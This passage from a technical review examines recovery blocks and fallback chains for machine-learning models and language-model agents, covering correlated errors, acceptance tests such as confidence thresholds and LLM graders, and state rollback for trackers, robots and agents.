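A deterministic copy of a model can avoid the model's input-specific errors only if it receives a changed input. In Machida's results on digits, the best independently trained alternate repeated 46 of the first network's 109 errors, while the best copy with a changed input repeated 70. On traffic signs, the alternate repeated 93 of 130 errors and the copy repeated 102, a difference of nine images that could easily disappear with another training run. Machida compared lists of errors and did not run a fallback chain of either kind.

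Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning gives a more general result for a language model that samples its answers. Suppose that half of all training runs produce a model that gets a particular question wrong 90 per cent of the time, and the other half produce one that gets it wrong 10 per cent of the time. A first answer is wrong half the time. A model that has given a wrong answer is probably from the worse half, so a second sample from it is wrong with probability 82 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a sample from a separately trained model. On average over training runs, a separately trained model never repeats more errors than a second sample from the same model, because the mean of the squares of a set of numbers is never less than the square of their mean. The advantage disappears if, for each question, every training run gives the same chance of error.

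That argument assumes both models come from the same training process and are therefore equally good on average. Chen reports experimental support for this condition. When the models were matched in quality, merging answers from diverse models beat merging several answers from one model. Chen also cites earlier work in which repeated samples from the best single model often beat a mixture of different models, because the mixture included weaker ones.

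Those experiments merged all the answers, so a weak model could make the combined answer worse. In a recovery block, a less accurate model can still be the better alternate, as the support vector machine was by a narrow margin on traffic signs. False alarms reduce this advantage because each one sends the alternate a question that the primary answered correctly, and a weaker model is more likely to replace that right answer with a wrong one.

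## Whether an error can be detected without knowing the right answer

Two rates describe how good an acceptance test is. The missed-error rate is the share of wrong outputs it passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects. Making a test stricter usually reduces missed errors but increases false alarms.

### Confidence thresholds

The test that takes the least computation uses a number the classifier already produces. Most neural networks for classification end with a softmax, a formula that turns their scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Engineers treat the largest of these as the model's confidence and reject the output if it is below a threshold, such as 80 per cent. *ShiftGuard* (2026) and *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) both cite comparisons in which more elaborate scores rarely detected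 a classifier's errors better than this confidence score.

The confidence threshold has to suit the model. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, rejected outputs with a confidence below 80 per cent from five classifiers that sort records of network traffic into normal activity and attacks. With logistic regression, a simple statistical method, this cut wrong answers from 24.5 to 1.7 per cent of inputs but rejected 62 per cent of outputs. With a random forest, it rejected only 0.1 per cent of outputs, and wrong answers stayed at 12.3 per cent because nearly all of them had a confidence above 80 per cent. A single decision tree assigned full confidence to every output, so no threshold could have caught its errors.

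Confident errors are a bigger problem when inputs differ from the training data. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested this with a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital system than the training images. The more the test data differed from the training data, the further the classifiers fell short of rejecting all their errors and nothing else. Temperature scaling, a standard way to rescale the scores, brought average confidence closer to average accuracy on CIFAR-100 but did not eliminate this shortfall. It largely preserves the order of the outputs by confidence, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one usually still does.

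Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, attribute part of the problem to reducing everything the network has computed about an image to a single confidence score. Two images can have the same score even if the network's internal features for one are unlike those of any training image in its class. Their method, CANARY, also checks how typical the features are. It ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons on shifted data. The gains were largest on natural shifts and small where confidence already worked well.

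### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A test can also reject an input that differs too much from the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to show why such a test catches some errors and not others. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training set may contain too few examples. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the training set covers, because engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The test has a good chance of flagging the Chinese sign and some chance of flagging the rare one. It will probably pass the unlearned sign, since the training set contained similar images.

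Unfamiliar inputs are not always the ones a model gets wrong, as Ferreira and colleagues stress in their survey of monitors. In Khokhar and colleagues' network data, one of their input checkers rejected the same 22.2 per cent of inputs whichever classifier it protected. A decision tree would have answered 44 per cent of those rejected inputs wrongly, but naive Bayes only 7 per cent, so the checker reduced naive Bayes's wrong answers only from 26.9 to 25.3 per cent of all inputs.

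Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many detectors measure something other than unfamiliarity. Some measure the classifier's uncertainty, which can be high for an ordinary but ambiguous image. Others measure how far the image's features are from those of the training images, but an unfamiliar object can have familiar features if the classifier ignores what makes it different. They found that larger models and more data did not remove these errors.

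Rejecting an unfamiliar input does not mean that another model can handle it. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose model has no class for dogs. None of the model's outputs can be right, so the researchers advise against any response that depends on getting a better prediction. An alternate model with the same classes could not classify the dog correctly either.

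### Agreement and plausibility

Another test is to run a second model and reject the output if the two disagree, as Afrin and Machida's chains did. This misses an error whenever both models give the same wrong answer. In the typical Helm pair, the second model was wrong on 57 per cent of the questions the first got wrong, and it chose the same wrong option in 60 per cent of those cases. An agreement test would therefore miss about 34 per cent of the first model's errors. It would also reject about 18 per cent of the first model's correct answers, because the second model gets those questions wrong.

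Two models can both be highly confident in the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on graduate-level science questions and found that when they shared a wrong answer, both were highly confident in it. The comparison covered only 46 questions, and some of the shared errors may be faults in the test, such as one question where all four models answered D and the official answer was B.

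Agreement is more informative when the second model works differently from the first. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) checks an object detector with SAM3, a model that searches an image for whatever a text prompt names. If the detector reports a potted plant, SAM3 searches for a potted plant, and the system rejects the report if SAM3 finds none in that place. In one analysis of familiar objects, SAM3 did not confirm 5 per cent of the detector's reports. Nearly all of these were the detector's mistakes (4.73 per cent of all reports), and the rest were correct reports rejected in error (0.27 per cent).

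A second model can check the first model's answer without generating its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) runs the answer through the second model once and measures how improbable each token is under that model. The method is aimed at errors the first model makes with high confidence. It presumably fails when both models have learned the same misconception, since both will then assign the wrong answer a high probability.

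A plausibility rule relies on a fact about the task instead, like the map that shows no limit above 50 in the village. Some rules follow from mathematics. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) checks programs in which a language model has formulated an optimisation problem, such as finding a factory's most profitable production plan. Its rules come from sensitivity analysis, the theory of how the best plan changes when the data change. For example, giving the factory more raw material cannot lower its highest possible profit. A program that breaks such a rule must be wrong, so the test cannot raise a false alarm. But a program with the wrong price for one product could still satisfy the rule, and the paper proves limits on what its tests can detect.

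### Tests for the output of language models

Language models often have to return answers in a fixed format, such as JSON, which labels each value so that another program can read it. A format check reliably catches a missing bracket or field, but a well-formed answer can still be wrong. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), even models that followed the required structure more than 97 per cent of the time got 17 to 31 per cent of the values wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) notes that retrying after a format error repairs invalid JSON but does not correct wrong answers in valid JSON.

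Many systems now prevent format errors by blocking any token that would break the format. This can make the remaining errors harder for a recovery block to detect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect on function calls, which a model uses to run other programs. With Qwen3-8B, the share of valid calls rose by 15.5 percentage points, but the share of correct calls rose by only 5.5. The other 10 points or so were incorrect calls that a format check would have rejected before and now passes. Without another test, the recovery block would never switch to the alternate for these calls.

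When the output is a program, the acceptance test can run it. Running the program is a much stronger test, but it covers only the behaviour that someone thought to check. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The tests checked the output of a function that makes special characters safe to display, but not the separate function that turns web addresses into links. A patch that left the second function unfixed therefore passed every test.

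That patch belongs to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests written by the developers. *SWE-Proof* (2026) wrote further tests for patches that had passed all the original ones, and 26.8 per cent failed. *UTBoost* (2025) found 26 tasks with insufficient tests, and 15.7 per cent of the patches that had passed those tests were wrong. Both figures are shares of accepted patches, whereas a missed-error rate is a share of wrong patches. If half of a model's patches pass and the tests never reject a correct one, the 26.8 per cent figure implies that the tests miss about 21 per cent of wrong patches.

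Different kinds of test catch different errors. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 patches that had passed the benchmark. Running all the developers' tests caught 68 wrong patches. Comparing how each patch behaved with how the developers' own fix behaved flagged 260, of which 215 had passed the developers' tests. People then examined 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51. A recovery block has no developers' fix to compare with at run time, though it could compare programs written by two different models in the same way.

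Language models can also write the tests, but faulty tests can cause false alarms. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reports that between 0.7 and 2.3 per cent of such tests were wrong, usually because they required behaviour that the specification had left open. Even a low rate matters, because a program has to pass every test. If 1 per cent of tests are faulty and there are 50, a correct program has about a 40 per cent chance of meeting at least one faulty test. The software that ran the tests was a bigger problem, because it marked every test of one common type as failed without reporting an error.

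Designers often use another language model to grade answers that can't be checked by running them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a grader that passed 33.6 per cent of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2 per cent of correct ones. Results depend on the task. In *HALLMARK* (2026), three models caught between 66 and 73 per cent of 90 false citations that a language model had invented, but at least 92 per cent of the citations that the researchers had designed to deceive them.

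In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied what makes grading succeed. They had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then grade one another's solutions. On harder problems, the graders rejected more correct answers but were not consistently worse at catching wrong ones. Stronger models' errors were harder to catch. Replacing the primary model with a better one can therefore reduce the number of errors but raise the share of them that graders miss. The study used GPT-4o and open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and both graders and the models they grade are stronger today.

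Filtering answers with a grader also helps a weaker model. With GPT-4o as the grader, the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, a model three times its size, shrank by 75.7 per cent. This figure counts only the answers the grader kept, so it leaves out the computation used to generate the rejected ones.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Let *p* be a model's accuracy, *f* the test's false-alarm rate and *m* its missed-error rate. (In earlier formulas, *f* was an error rate.) The test rejects an output with probability

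*r* = *pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)

where the first term counts correct outputs and the second counts wrong ones. The model delivers a correct answer with probability *p*(1 − *f*) and a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*m*.

Suppose *p* is 0.9, *f* is 0.05 and *m* is 0.2. The table shows the effect of adding one alternate with the same accuracy and the same kind of test.

| System | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
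|---|---|---|---|
| One model without a test | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| One model with the test | 85.5% | 2% | 12.5% |
| Adding an identical copy | 85.5% | 2% | 12.5% |
| Adding a model that repeats 60% of the first one's errors | 92.6% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| Adding a fully independent model | 96.2% | 2.25% | 1.6% |

Falling back to an identical copy changes nothing, whether the test rejected a wrong answer or a correct one. With a fully independent model, the second attempt succeeds or fails at the same rates as the first. The shares of correct and wrong answers therefore both grow by a factor of 1 + *r*, where *r* is the share of answers the test rejects, and the unanswered share falls from *r* to *r*².

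The row with 60 per cent overlap is closer to what experiments have found. It assumes that the test's second verdict is independent of its first. Out of 10,000 inputs, the test rejects 1,250 of the primary's answers, and 800 of these are errors. The alternate then delivers about 712 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. About 88 per cent of the alternate's delivered answers are right, compared with 98 per cent of the primary's, because the alternate receives harder inputs.

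### Inputs that every model gets wrong

The average hides a worse problem. Consider only the inputs that every model in the chain gets wrong, such as the dog on the road. No answer can be correct, so the best outcome is a report of failure. With one model, the test misses the error 20 per cent of the time. Each alternate produces another wrong answer and gives the test another chance to miss. If the misses are independent, a chain of *n* models delivers a wrong answer with probability

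1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If every model gets an input wrong, and the test misses 20 per cent of errors independently, the chance that the system accepts a wrong answer is 20 per cent with one model, 49 per cent with three and 67 per cent with five. With the mathematics grader that missed 33.6 per cent of errors, it would be 34, 71 and 87 per cent. Every alternate makes the system less safe on these inputs because it gives the test another wrong answer to accept.

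In practice the misses are unlikely to be independent. If all the models give the same wrong answer and the test always treats that answer alike, the probability of delivering it stays at 20 per cent however long the chain is. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives a way to calculate cases in between, by letting the chance of a miss vary from input to input. With an average miss rate of 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same input, the probability of delivering a wrong answer would be 39 per cent for a chain of three models and 48 per cent for a chain of five.

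Han studies a different arrangement, in which one answer has to pass several checks. This could offset the growth in missed errors, but it helps less when the checks tend to miss the same errors. In Han's example, half of the answers are correct before any check, and each check misses 30 per cent of errors on average and never rejects a correct answer. If the misses were independent, five checks would leave 0.24 per cent of the accepted answers wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between misses, they leave 4.7 per cent wrong, about 20 times as many. The errors that get past the first few checks are mostly hard to catch, so later checks catch a smaller share of them.

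These results come from a mathematical model and simulated data, but real graders do have such blind spots. Han cites a study in which 14 open models missed 64.5 per cent of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when they came from outside. Han therefore recommends adding a different kind of check, such as a model from another family or an external tool, rather than more checks of the same kind. If the checks also reject some correct answers, adding more can eventually lower the share of accepted answers that are right.

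### An experiment with classifiers that may reject

Khokhar and colleagues built recovery blocks from small classifiers that can withhold an answer, and compared them with single classifiers and with voting. Some classifiers had a confidence check with an 80 per cent threshold. Others had an input check, in which a second model looks for suspicious inputs. A third group had both checks, a combination they call a safety wrapper, and rejected an output if either failed.

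The three tabular datasets covered network attacks, software errors and faults in a metro train, and each classifier had to separate normal operation from anomalies. The three image datasets showed flowers, food and facial expressions. Each had 7 to 10 classes and images of at most 96 by 96 pixels.

Khokhar and colleagues used half of each dataset for training and included inputs in the test data that were meant to be unknown to the classifiers. For the tabular data, they removed some kinds of anomaly, such as oil leaks in the train, from the training set so that these appeared only in the test set. For the images, they rotated pictures, changed colours, added noise, made adversarial changes and generated new pictures with a neural network. Unknown inputs made up 8 to 20 per cent of the tabular test sets and 20 per cent of the image test sets.

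Results for single classifiers were mixed. On the train data, an input check removed 99.8 per cent of a random forest's errors, and nearly everything it rejected would have been wrong. On the network data, a wrapper reduced the random forest's wrong answers from 12.3 to 2.5 per cent of inputs, but it rejected 22.3 per cent of outputs, more than half of which were correct.

Khokhar and colleagues then arranged the classifiers in two recovery blocks for each type of data. RB1 contains only classifiers with few wrong answers. RB2 is the same chain plus a final classifier that rejects little or nothing. The table lists the classifiers in order, with each one's results when run alone, averaged over three datasets.

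| Position | Tabular data | Rejected | Wrong | Images | Rejected | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logistic regression, both checks | 35.2% | 2.9% | AlexNet, both checks | 44.9% | 5.6% |
| 2 | XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees), both checks | 16.9% | 2.6% | VGG11, both checks | 33.6% | 7.0% |
| 3 | Random forest, input check | 15.9% | 2.7% | DenseNet, confidence check | 32.7% | 5.1% |
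| 4 | Decision tree, input check | 13.8% | 1.6% | Inception, both checks | 29.7% | 6.4% |
| 5 | Decision tree, confidence check (RB2 only) | 0% | 10.4% | Inception, confidence check | 27.9% | 6.5% |
| 6 | – | – | – | DenseNet, input check (RB2 only) | 3.2% | 18.1% |

The order follows the paper's recommendation to start with classifiers that give few wrong answers, even if they reject many inputs, and to put those that reject less later. If the first classifier rarely rejects an input, the others hardly ever run, and the recovery block behaves almost exactly like its first member. Putting fast classifiers first also saves time, but this can conflict with the recommended order when the most careful classifier is slow.

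Adding a model to a chain also helps little if it uses the same check as the model before it. The second and third tabular classifiers use the same input checker. Both rejected the same 16 per cent or so of inputs, which was almost everything that either rejected, so the third could answer only about 1 per cent of inputs that the second had rejected.

On tabular data, both recovery blocks gave about as many correct answers as a plain random forest, and RB1 also turned many wrong answers into rejections. On images, RB2 behaved much like a plain DenseNet, with few rejections and many errors. Voting left the fewest wrong answers on both kinds of data because it needs several classifiers to agree, whereas a recovery block delivers an answer as soon as one classifier passes its checks. However, voting also gave fewer correct answers.

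Khokhar and colleagues recommend the recovery block when accuracy matters most, and an input check when the system can tolerate more missing answers. They chose the 80 per cent threshold after looking at their results and did not tune the classifiers for each task, so other settings could change the ranking.

### Why a permissive last model removes the protection

Khokhar and colleagues also measured how often each system rejected the unknown inputs. The single classifiers in the table are random forests for the tabular data and DenseNets for the images.

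| System | Network attacks | Software errors | Train faults | Faces | Flowers | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier, confidence check | 0% | 4% | 0% | 90% | 32% | 26% |
| Single classifier, input check | 83% | 82% | 100% | 99% | 83% | 86% |
| Single classifier, both checks | 78% | 50% | 98% | 100% | 87% | 89% |
| RB1 | 73% | 48% | 98% | 82% | 19% | 12% |
| RB2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82% | 17% | 11% |
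| Voting | 83% | 82% | 100% | 90% | 37% | 25% |

On flowers and food, RB1 rejected only 19 and 12 per cent of unknown images, compared with 87 and 89 per cent for a single DenseNet with both checks. A recovery block reports failure only if every member rejects the input, so it can't reject more inputs than the member that rejects the fewest. RB1 for images includes a DenseNet with only a confidence check, which rejected 32 and 26 per cent by itself, so RB1 could not exceed those rates even with stricter classifiers before it.

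A recovery block leaves an input unanswered only if every member rejects it, so the order of the members affects only which member answers the other inputs. A block with a classifier that never rejects therefore answers every input, which is why RB2 rejected none of the unknown tabular inputs.

The last two members of the tabular RB2, the fourth and fifth, also use the same decision tree. The fourth withholds the tree's answer if the input looks suspicious, and the fifth, which has no input check, then delivers it. On the train data, 99.5 per cent of the withheld answers would have been wrong, so the last step mostly turned safe rejections into errors. On the network data, only 44 per cent would have been wrong, so delivering them could add correct answers as well as wrong ones.

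A low rejection rate is not always a failure, since a rotated photograph still shows the same flower and a classifier may correctly label an unknown attack as an anomaly. The image rates also conflict with the paper's other results. DenseNet with an input check supposedly rejected 83 to 99 per cent of unknown images, which made up a fifth of the test set. Those rejections alone would be about 18 per cent of all images, yet the same classifier rejected only 3.2 per cent in total. The tabular rates do not have this problem. The limit set by the most permissive member follows from the design of a recovery block, so it holds whatever the exact rates are.

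Letting an early model stop the chain can avoid the problem. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) sets two confidence thresholds for every language model except the last. If a model's confidence is above the higher threshold, the system delivers its answer. If it is between the two, the system calls the next model. If it is below the lower threshold, the system gives no answer and calls no more models.

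Suppose the chain stops after half of all rejections on inputs that no model can handle. With a test that independently misses 20 per cent of errors, three models would then deliver a wrong answer on 31 per cent of these inputs instead of 49, and five models on 33 per cent instead of 67. Stopping early also gives up some questions that an alternate would have answered correctly. Low confidence is a poor reason to stop, because it does not distinguish inputs that are hard for the first model from those that no model can handle. A map or an input check might distinguish them if it shows that the input lies outside what any of the models learned.

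## What has to be restored before another model takes over

The sign classifier needs almost no state restored before an alternate runs. It handles each image separately and its weights don't change, so a wrong answer on one image doesn't affect the next. The surrounding program only has to restore the previous speed limit.

Other systems have more to restore. A tracker following a pedestrian through a video updates its estimate of her position with every frame. A controller moves a robot or a car. A language-model agent runs programs and uses online services to carry out a task. By the time an acceptance test rejects an output from one of these systems, the output may already have changed the model's memory, data that other programs have read, or the position of a vehicle. It may also have triggered an action that nobody can undo.

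### The model's own memory

Suppose the tracker wrongly registers the pedestrian as having left the picture and deletes her from its memory. An alternate that starts from that memory has no pedestrian to track, so the system needs a copy of the memory from before the bad frame. If the test takes ten frames to detect a missing pedestrian, the system needs copies going back ten frames.

Usually only a copy of the same model can use that memory. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one input to the next, and the meaning of those numbers depends on the network's weights, which differ between training runs. An independently trained alternate can build its own memory by running alongside the primary on every frame, but this loses the computation that a recovery block saves by running alternates only when they are needed. The alternate can instead start when it is needed and work through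 the recent frames. At 30 frames a second and 10 milliseconds of processing per frame, an alternate that needs the last two seconds of video would catch up with the live picture in about 0.9 seconds.

A language model's memory includes the KV cache, which stores the results of processing the text so far. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that abandoned a line of work and removed its text, while the server kept the cache. In 25 of 63 cases, the leftover cache changed a decision that the system was meant to protect. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. A different model would have to build its own cache anyway, so this is mainly a risk when the same model tries again.

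### Outputs that other models have already used

Restoring one model is not enough if another has already used its output. *HAMS* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that keeps a graph of connected models consistent when a machine crashes. Each model with a memory has a backup copy on another machine.

An older approach is to save each model's memory periodically. After a crash, the system loads the last save and reprocesses the inputs that came after it. On graphics processors this may not reproduce the lost memory, because rounding can differ between runs. Zhao and colleagues tried it with an image classifier that kept learning in service. Before the failure, the classifier had labelled the 34th image a truck, with a score of 0.5953 against 0.5884 for a cloud. After the replay, the scores were 0.5921 and 0.5943, so the label changed to cloud. Any model that had already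 received "truck" would then be using a label that no longer matched the restored classifier's.

HAMS copies the memory after every batch of inputs instead. Take two models with memories, A and B, where B uses A's outputs:

1. A processes a batch and sends its output to B at once.
2. While A computes its next batch, HAMS copies A's memory to A's backup. A can keep running because a typical network only reads its memory during most of the computation and changes it at the end.
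3. B processes A's output, and HAMS sends B's new memory to B's backup. That backup does not adopt it until A's backup has confirmed that it has A's.

If A's machine crashes before A's backup has the new memory, both backups are still one batch behind. HAMS switches to both backups, which process the batch again. A's backup may give a slightly different answer than A did, but HAMS has discarded everything that depended on the first answer. HAMS withholds the reply to the user until every backup has the memory the reply depends on.

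In tests on six services, HAMS recovered a crashed model with a memory in 116 to 254 milliseconds, while replaying inputs from a saved state took 21 to 124 seconds. HAMS took longer to recover models without a memory, about 320 milliseconds on average, because they have no backup of their own and HAMS first has to connect a shared standby to the graph. With batches of 64 inputs, HAMS added 0.5 to 3.7 per cent to the normal response time.

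HAMS handles crashes but not wrong outputs. If A gives a wrong answer and keeps running, its backup still receives the resulting memory. A recovery block could adapt the waiting rule so that every backup waits both for A's memory to arrive and for A's output to pass the acceptance test.

### Robots and vehicles

No program can put a car back where it was two seconds ago. If the primary has steered towards a parked lorry, the alternate starts closer to the lorry than the primary did. Restoring the software alone could make matters worse because the car's saved position is out of date, so the alternate needs fresh measurements.

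A slow robot can sometimes retrace its steps. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) adds a detector of unfamiliar images to camera-based navigation models, and a method for finding which part of the image caused the alarm. If that part is on the left or right, the robot turns the other way. Otherwise it replays its recent movements in reverse, which should take it back through places where it was safe. Once the alarm stops, the navigation model takes over again. After a set number of failed attempts, the robot halts and asks for help.

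The table gives results for one navigation model on Spot, a four-legged robot, with 20 trials for each kind of failure. A trial counts as handled if the robot recovered or, where it had no way to recover, asked for help. The last column gives results when the robot chose its recovery moves at random.

| Failure | Right response | Handled | Handled with random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacked-out camera images | Ask for help | 100% | 100% |
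| Dead end | Ask for help | 95% | 75% |
| Blocked path with a way round | Recover | 75% | 55% |
| Moving obstacle suddenly close | Recover | 85% | 55% |

The robot also completed a 300-metre route from an indoor plaza through a park, recovering from several failures without human help. But retracing its path works only while the way back is clear, and someone may have stepped in behind the robot. A car on a motorway cannot safely reverse.

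*AutoAgent0* (2026) avoids much of the problem by checking each planned path before the car follows it. An existing driving model proposes paths, and rules score them on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. If none scores well enough, a vision-language model (Claude Opus 5 in the main tests) picks a manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, passing on one side or reversing. The software turns the manoeuvre into a path, which must pass the same check. If the path fails, the vision-language model receives the reasons and can choose again, up to three calls in all. If no path passes, the car brakes.

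The main tests used Fail2Drive, a set of simulated routes that includes unusual hazards. With the checks and recovery planning, the driving model SparseDriveV2 successfully completed 83.4 per cent of routes, up from 63.4 per cent. A stronger model, BridgeDrive, improved from 85.0 to 90.3 per cent. On a second benchmark, NavSafe-∞, SparseDriveV2 improved from 48.8 to 63.6 per cent, but its comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0. The next table shows how each part of the system affected SparseDriveV2 on Fail2Drive.

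| System | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With checks, braking if no path passes | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With checks, better detection of obstacles, and braking | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| The same, with a random manoeuvre before braking | 73.0% | 0.210 |
| The same, with a chosen and revised manoeuvre before braking | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The full system had almost three times as many collisions as the version that only braked, because moving past an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. Whether the extra completed routes justify this depends on how safe it is to stop. Choosing a manoeuvre at random led to more collisions and fewer completed routes than braking, so more options helped only when the system chose sensibly among them.

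Including the reasons for each rejection also raised the success rate with three calls from 77.3 to 83.4 per cent. Leaving them out, as in a classic recovery block, gave slightly fewer collisions (0.125 per route). The median request to Opus 5 took 4.7 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 65 metres, so the car needs a safe action to take while it waits.

InFeR returns control to the same navigation model after a few hand-written moves. AutoAgent0 falls back from the driving model to a different kind of planner and finally to braking, which makes it closer to Simplex. Neither is a chain of interchangeable models, so their results don't show how well a second driving model would perform from the position where the first one left the car.

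### An agent that has already acted

Much of what an agent changes is digital, so a system can often restore it exactly. Suppose a plumber asks an agent to raise the prices on his website by 10 per cent and email the new hourly rate to a regular customer. The old rate is £40, so the new one should be £44. The agent adds 20 per cent by mistake, writes £48 into the price files and emails that figure to the customer. An acceptance test then compares the old and new files and rejects the result.

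If the alternate starts from the changed files and calculates correctly, it will raise £48 to £52.80. Restoring a snapshot first prevents this by returning the figure to £40. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's files and running programs together, because restored files can conflict with a program that is still using the newer ones. To save time, it records only what has changed since the last snapshot. In tests on system and database administration, managing the state added 1 to 3 per cent to task time.

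The snapshot doesn't include the email, or the price list if another company hosts it. Restoring only the local state can create a new contradiction. In an example from Guo and colleagues, an agent corrects a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If the system restores only the local files, the report no longer matches the database.

For remote services, Planarian uses compensating actions, which are further requests that reverse earlier ones. When the agent changes a database, Planarian saves the old values and notes which rows are new. To roll back, it undoes the changes in reverse order, restoring the old values and deleting the new rows. This would return the plumber's rate to £40. However, it assumes that nobody else has been using the same data. If another customer had booked at £48 in the meantime, the rollback would correct the price list but leave that booking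 at the wrong price.

The only way to compensate for a wrong email is to send another. A correction tells the customer the right price, but she may already have called another plumber. Planarian rejects any request it cannot compensate for. Applying that rule to email would have prevented the mistake, but it would also have blocked every correct email.

A milder rule is to hold the email in an outbox until the price files have passed the test. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which holding external actions for validation reduced irreversible mistakes. The delay does no harm here because the agent can finish without hearing from the customer, but it would be a problem if the agent had to agree on the price with her first.

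Few research systems offer any kind of undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer included a way to reverse outside effects such as payments.

### Passing on the transcript

The system could also give the alternate the transcript, which records what the first model wrote, what it did and what results it got. The transcript doesn't restore anything by itself, so the alternate would have to repair each file, which may be impossible if the first model deleted the only copy. But the alternate needs some of this information even after a perfect restoration. Without it, the plumber's customer would get a second email quoting £44, with no explanation of the £48 in the first.

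The alternate may also copy the primary's mistake from the transcript. If the transcript contains the line "a 10 per cent increase on £40 gives £48", the alternate may accept the wrong figure instead of recalculating it. Suppose an alternate starting afresh would repair 70 per cent of the primary's errors. If reading the transcript led it to copy the error in half of those cases, it would repair only 35 per cent. The two models would then err together more often than tests in which the alternate started afresh had suggested.

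After a rollback, parts of the transcript are also out of date. It still records that the price files contain £48, although they contain £40 again. Guo and colleagues keep the whole record and add a notice of the rollback, with a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead remove the abandoned part and keep a structured summary of the goal, facts about the environment, progress in earlier attempts, and why the last attempt failed. The summary leaves out the current state, which the agent gets from the restored record. In the plumber's case, it could keep "the prices are in three files" but not "the hourly rate is £48".

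On three benchmarks of long tasks, this method raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points over other approaches. *AgentRewind* (2026) similarly restores both the agent's context and its environment while keeping a memory of earlier attempts. Keeping some memory matters most when the same model tries again. Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) that a system restored to a snapshot can keep failing and recovering if the cause of the failure is deterministic. A different model might break this cycle without knowing anything about the first attempt.

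A summary can mislead too, because a language model writes it. Yu and colleagues warn that drawing too broad a lesson from one failure may rule out approaches that would have worked. Their experiments measure recovery by the agent that made the mistake, so they don't show how often a different model would inherit that mistake.

A recovery block would probably be safer if it gave the next model the original request and a list of external effects that haven't been undone, such as "the customer has received an email quoting £48". The software that runs the agent can compile this list from its own log of actions, without including any of the first model's reasoning.

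## Whether to disable a primary model that has failed

After an alternate takes over from a rejected primary, the system must choose which model to run first on the next input. Randell's classic scheme runs the primary again. According to *Backward error recovery*, a set of lecture slides on the scheme, the primary runs first on entry to a recovery block, and the steps listed there take no account of rejections on earlier inputs. This suits hand-written programs that fail only in special cases, because the primary can probably handle the next input.

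The same reasoning applies to an input-specific error. An error on a snow-covered sign is no reason to stop using the best available classifier on the next, clean one. The alternate is often less accurate, and its designers may have accepted this because they expected it to run rarely. Fenn and colleagues note that whether a "limp home" alternate is good enough depends partly on how often it will be in charge. Disabling the primary puts the alternate in charge of every input, which would be bad if the alternate were something like Trustly's small built-in fraud model.

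The main reason to disable a failed primary is that its fault may persist. If a flipped bit in the weights makes all of the primary's outputs wrong, and the acceptance test misses a tenth of them, the system delivers a wrong answer on one input in ten until someone repairs the weights. Errors that the test catches also do some harm, because each failed attempt uses up time that the alternate may need, and an agent may have sent an email before the test catches the error. If an intruder has tampered with the model, every further input is another opportunity to misuse it.

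The primary model's output may be rejected because the model is damaged or because a healthy model was given a hard input. The rejection looks the same in both cases, so the system needs some other way to tell them apart.

### Disabling at the first rejection

Suppose the test rejects 2 per cent of a healthy primary's outputs, counting both real errors and false alarms. If the system disables the primary at the first rejection, the primary lasts 50 inputs on average. The first alternate then takes over and, with the same rejection rate, lasts another 50. A system with three healthy models would disable all of them after about 150 inputs, or 15 seconds for a camera system that classifies ten images a second.

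The true figure would be lower, because the alternate also has to answer the input on which the primary was rejected. Such inputs are harder than average, so one input may disable both models. A rejection rate of 2 per cent is also low. The test in the earlier example of a 90 per cent accurate model rejected 12.5 per cent of outputs, and at that rate the primary would be disabled after eight inputs.

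### How many rejections point to damage

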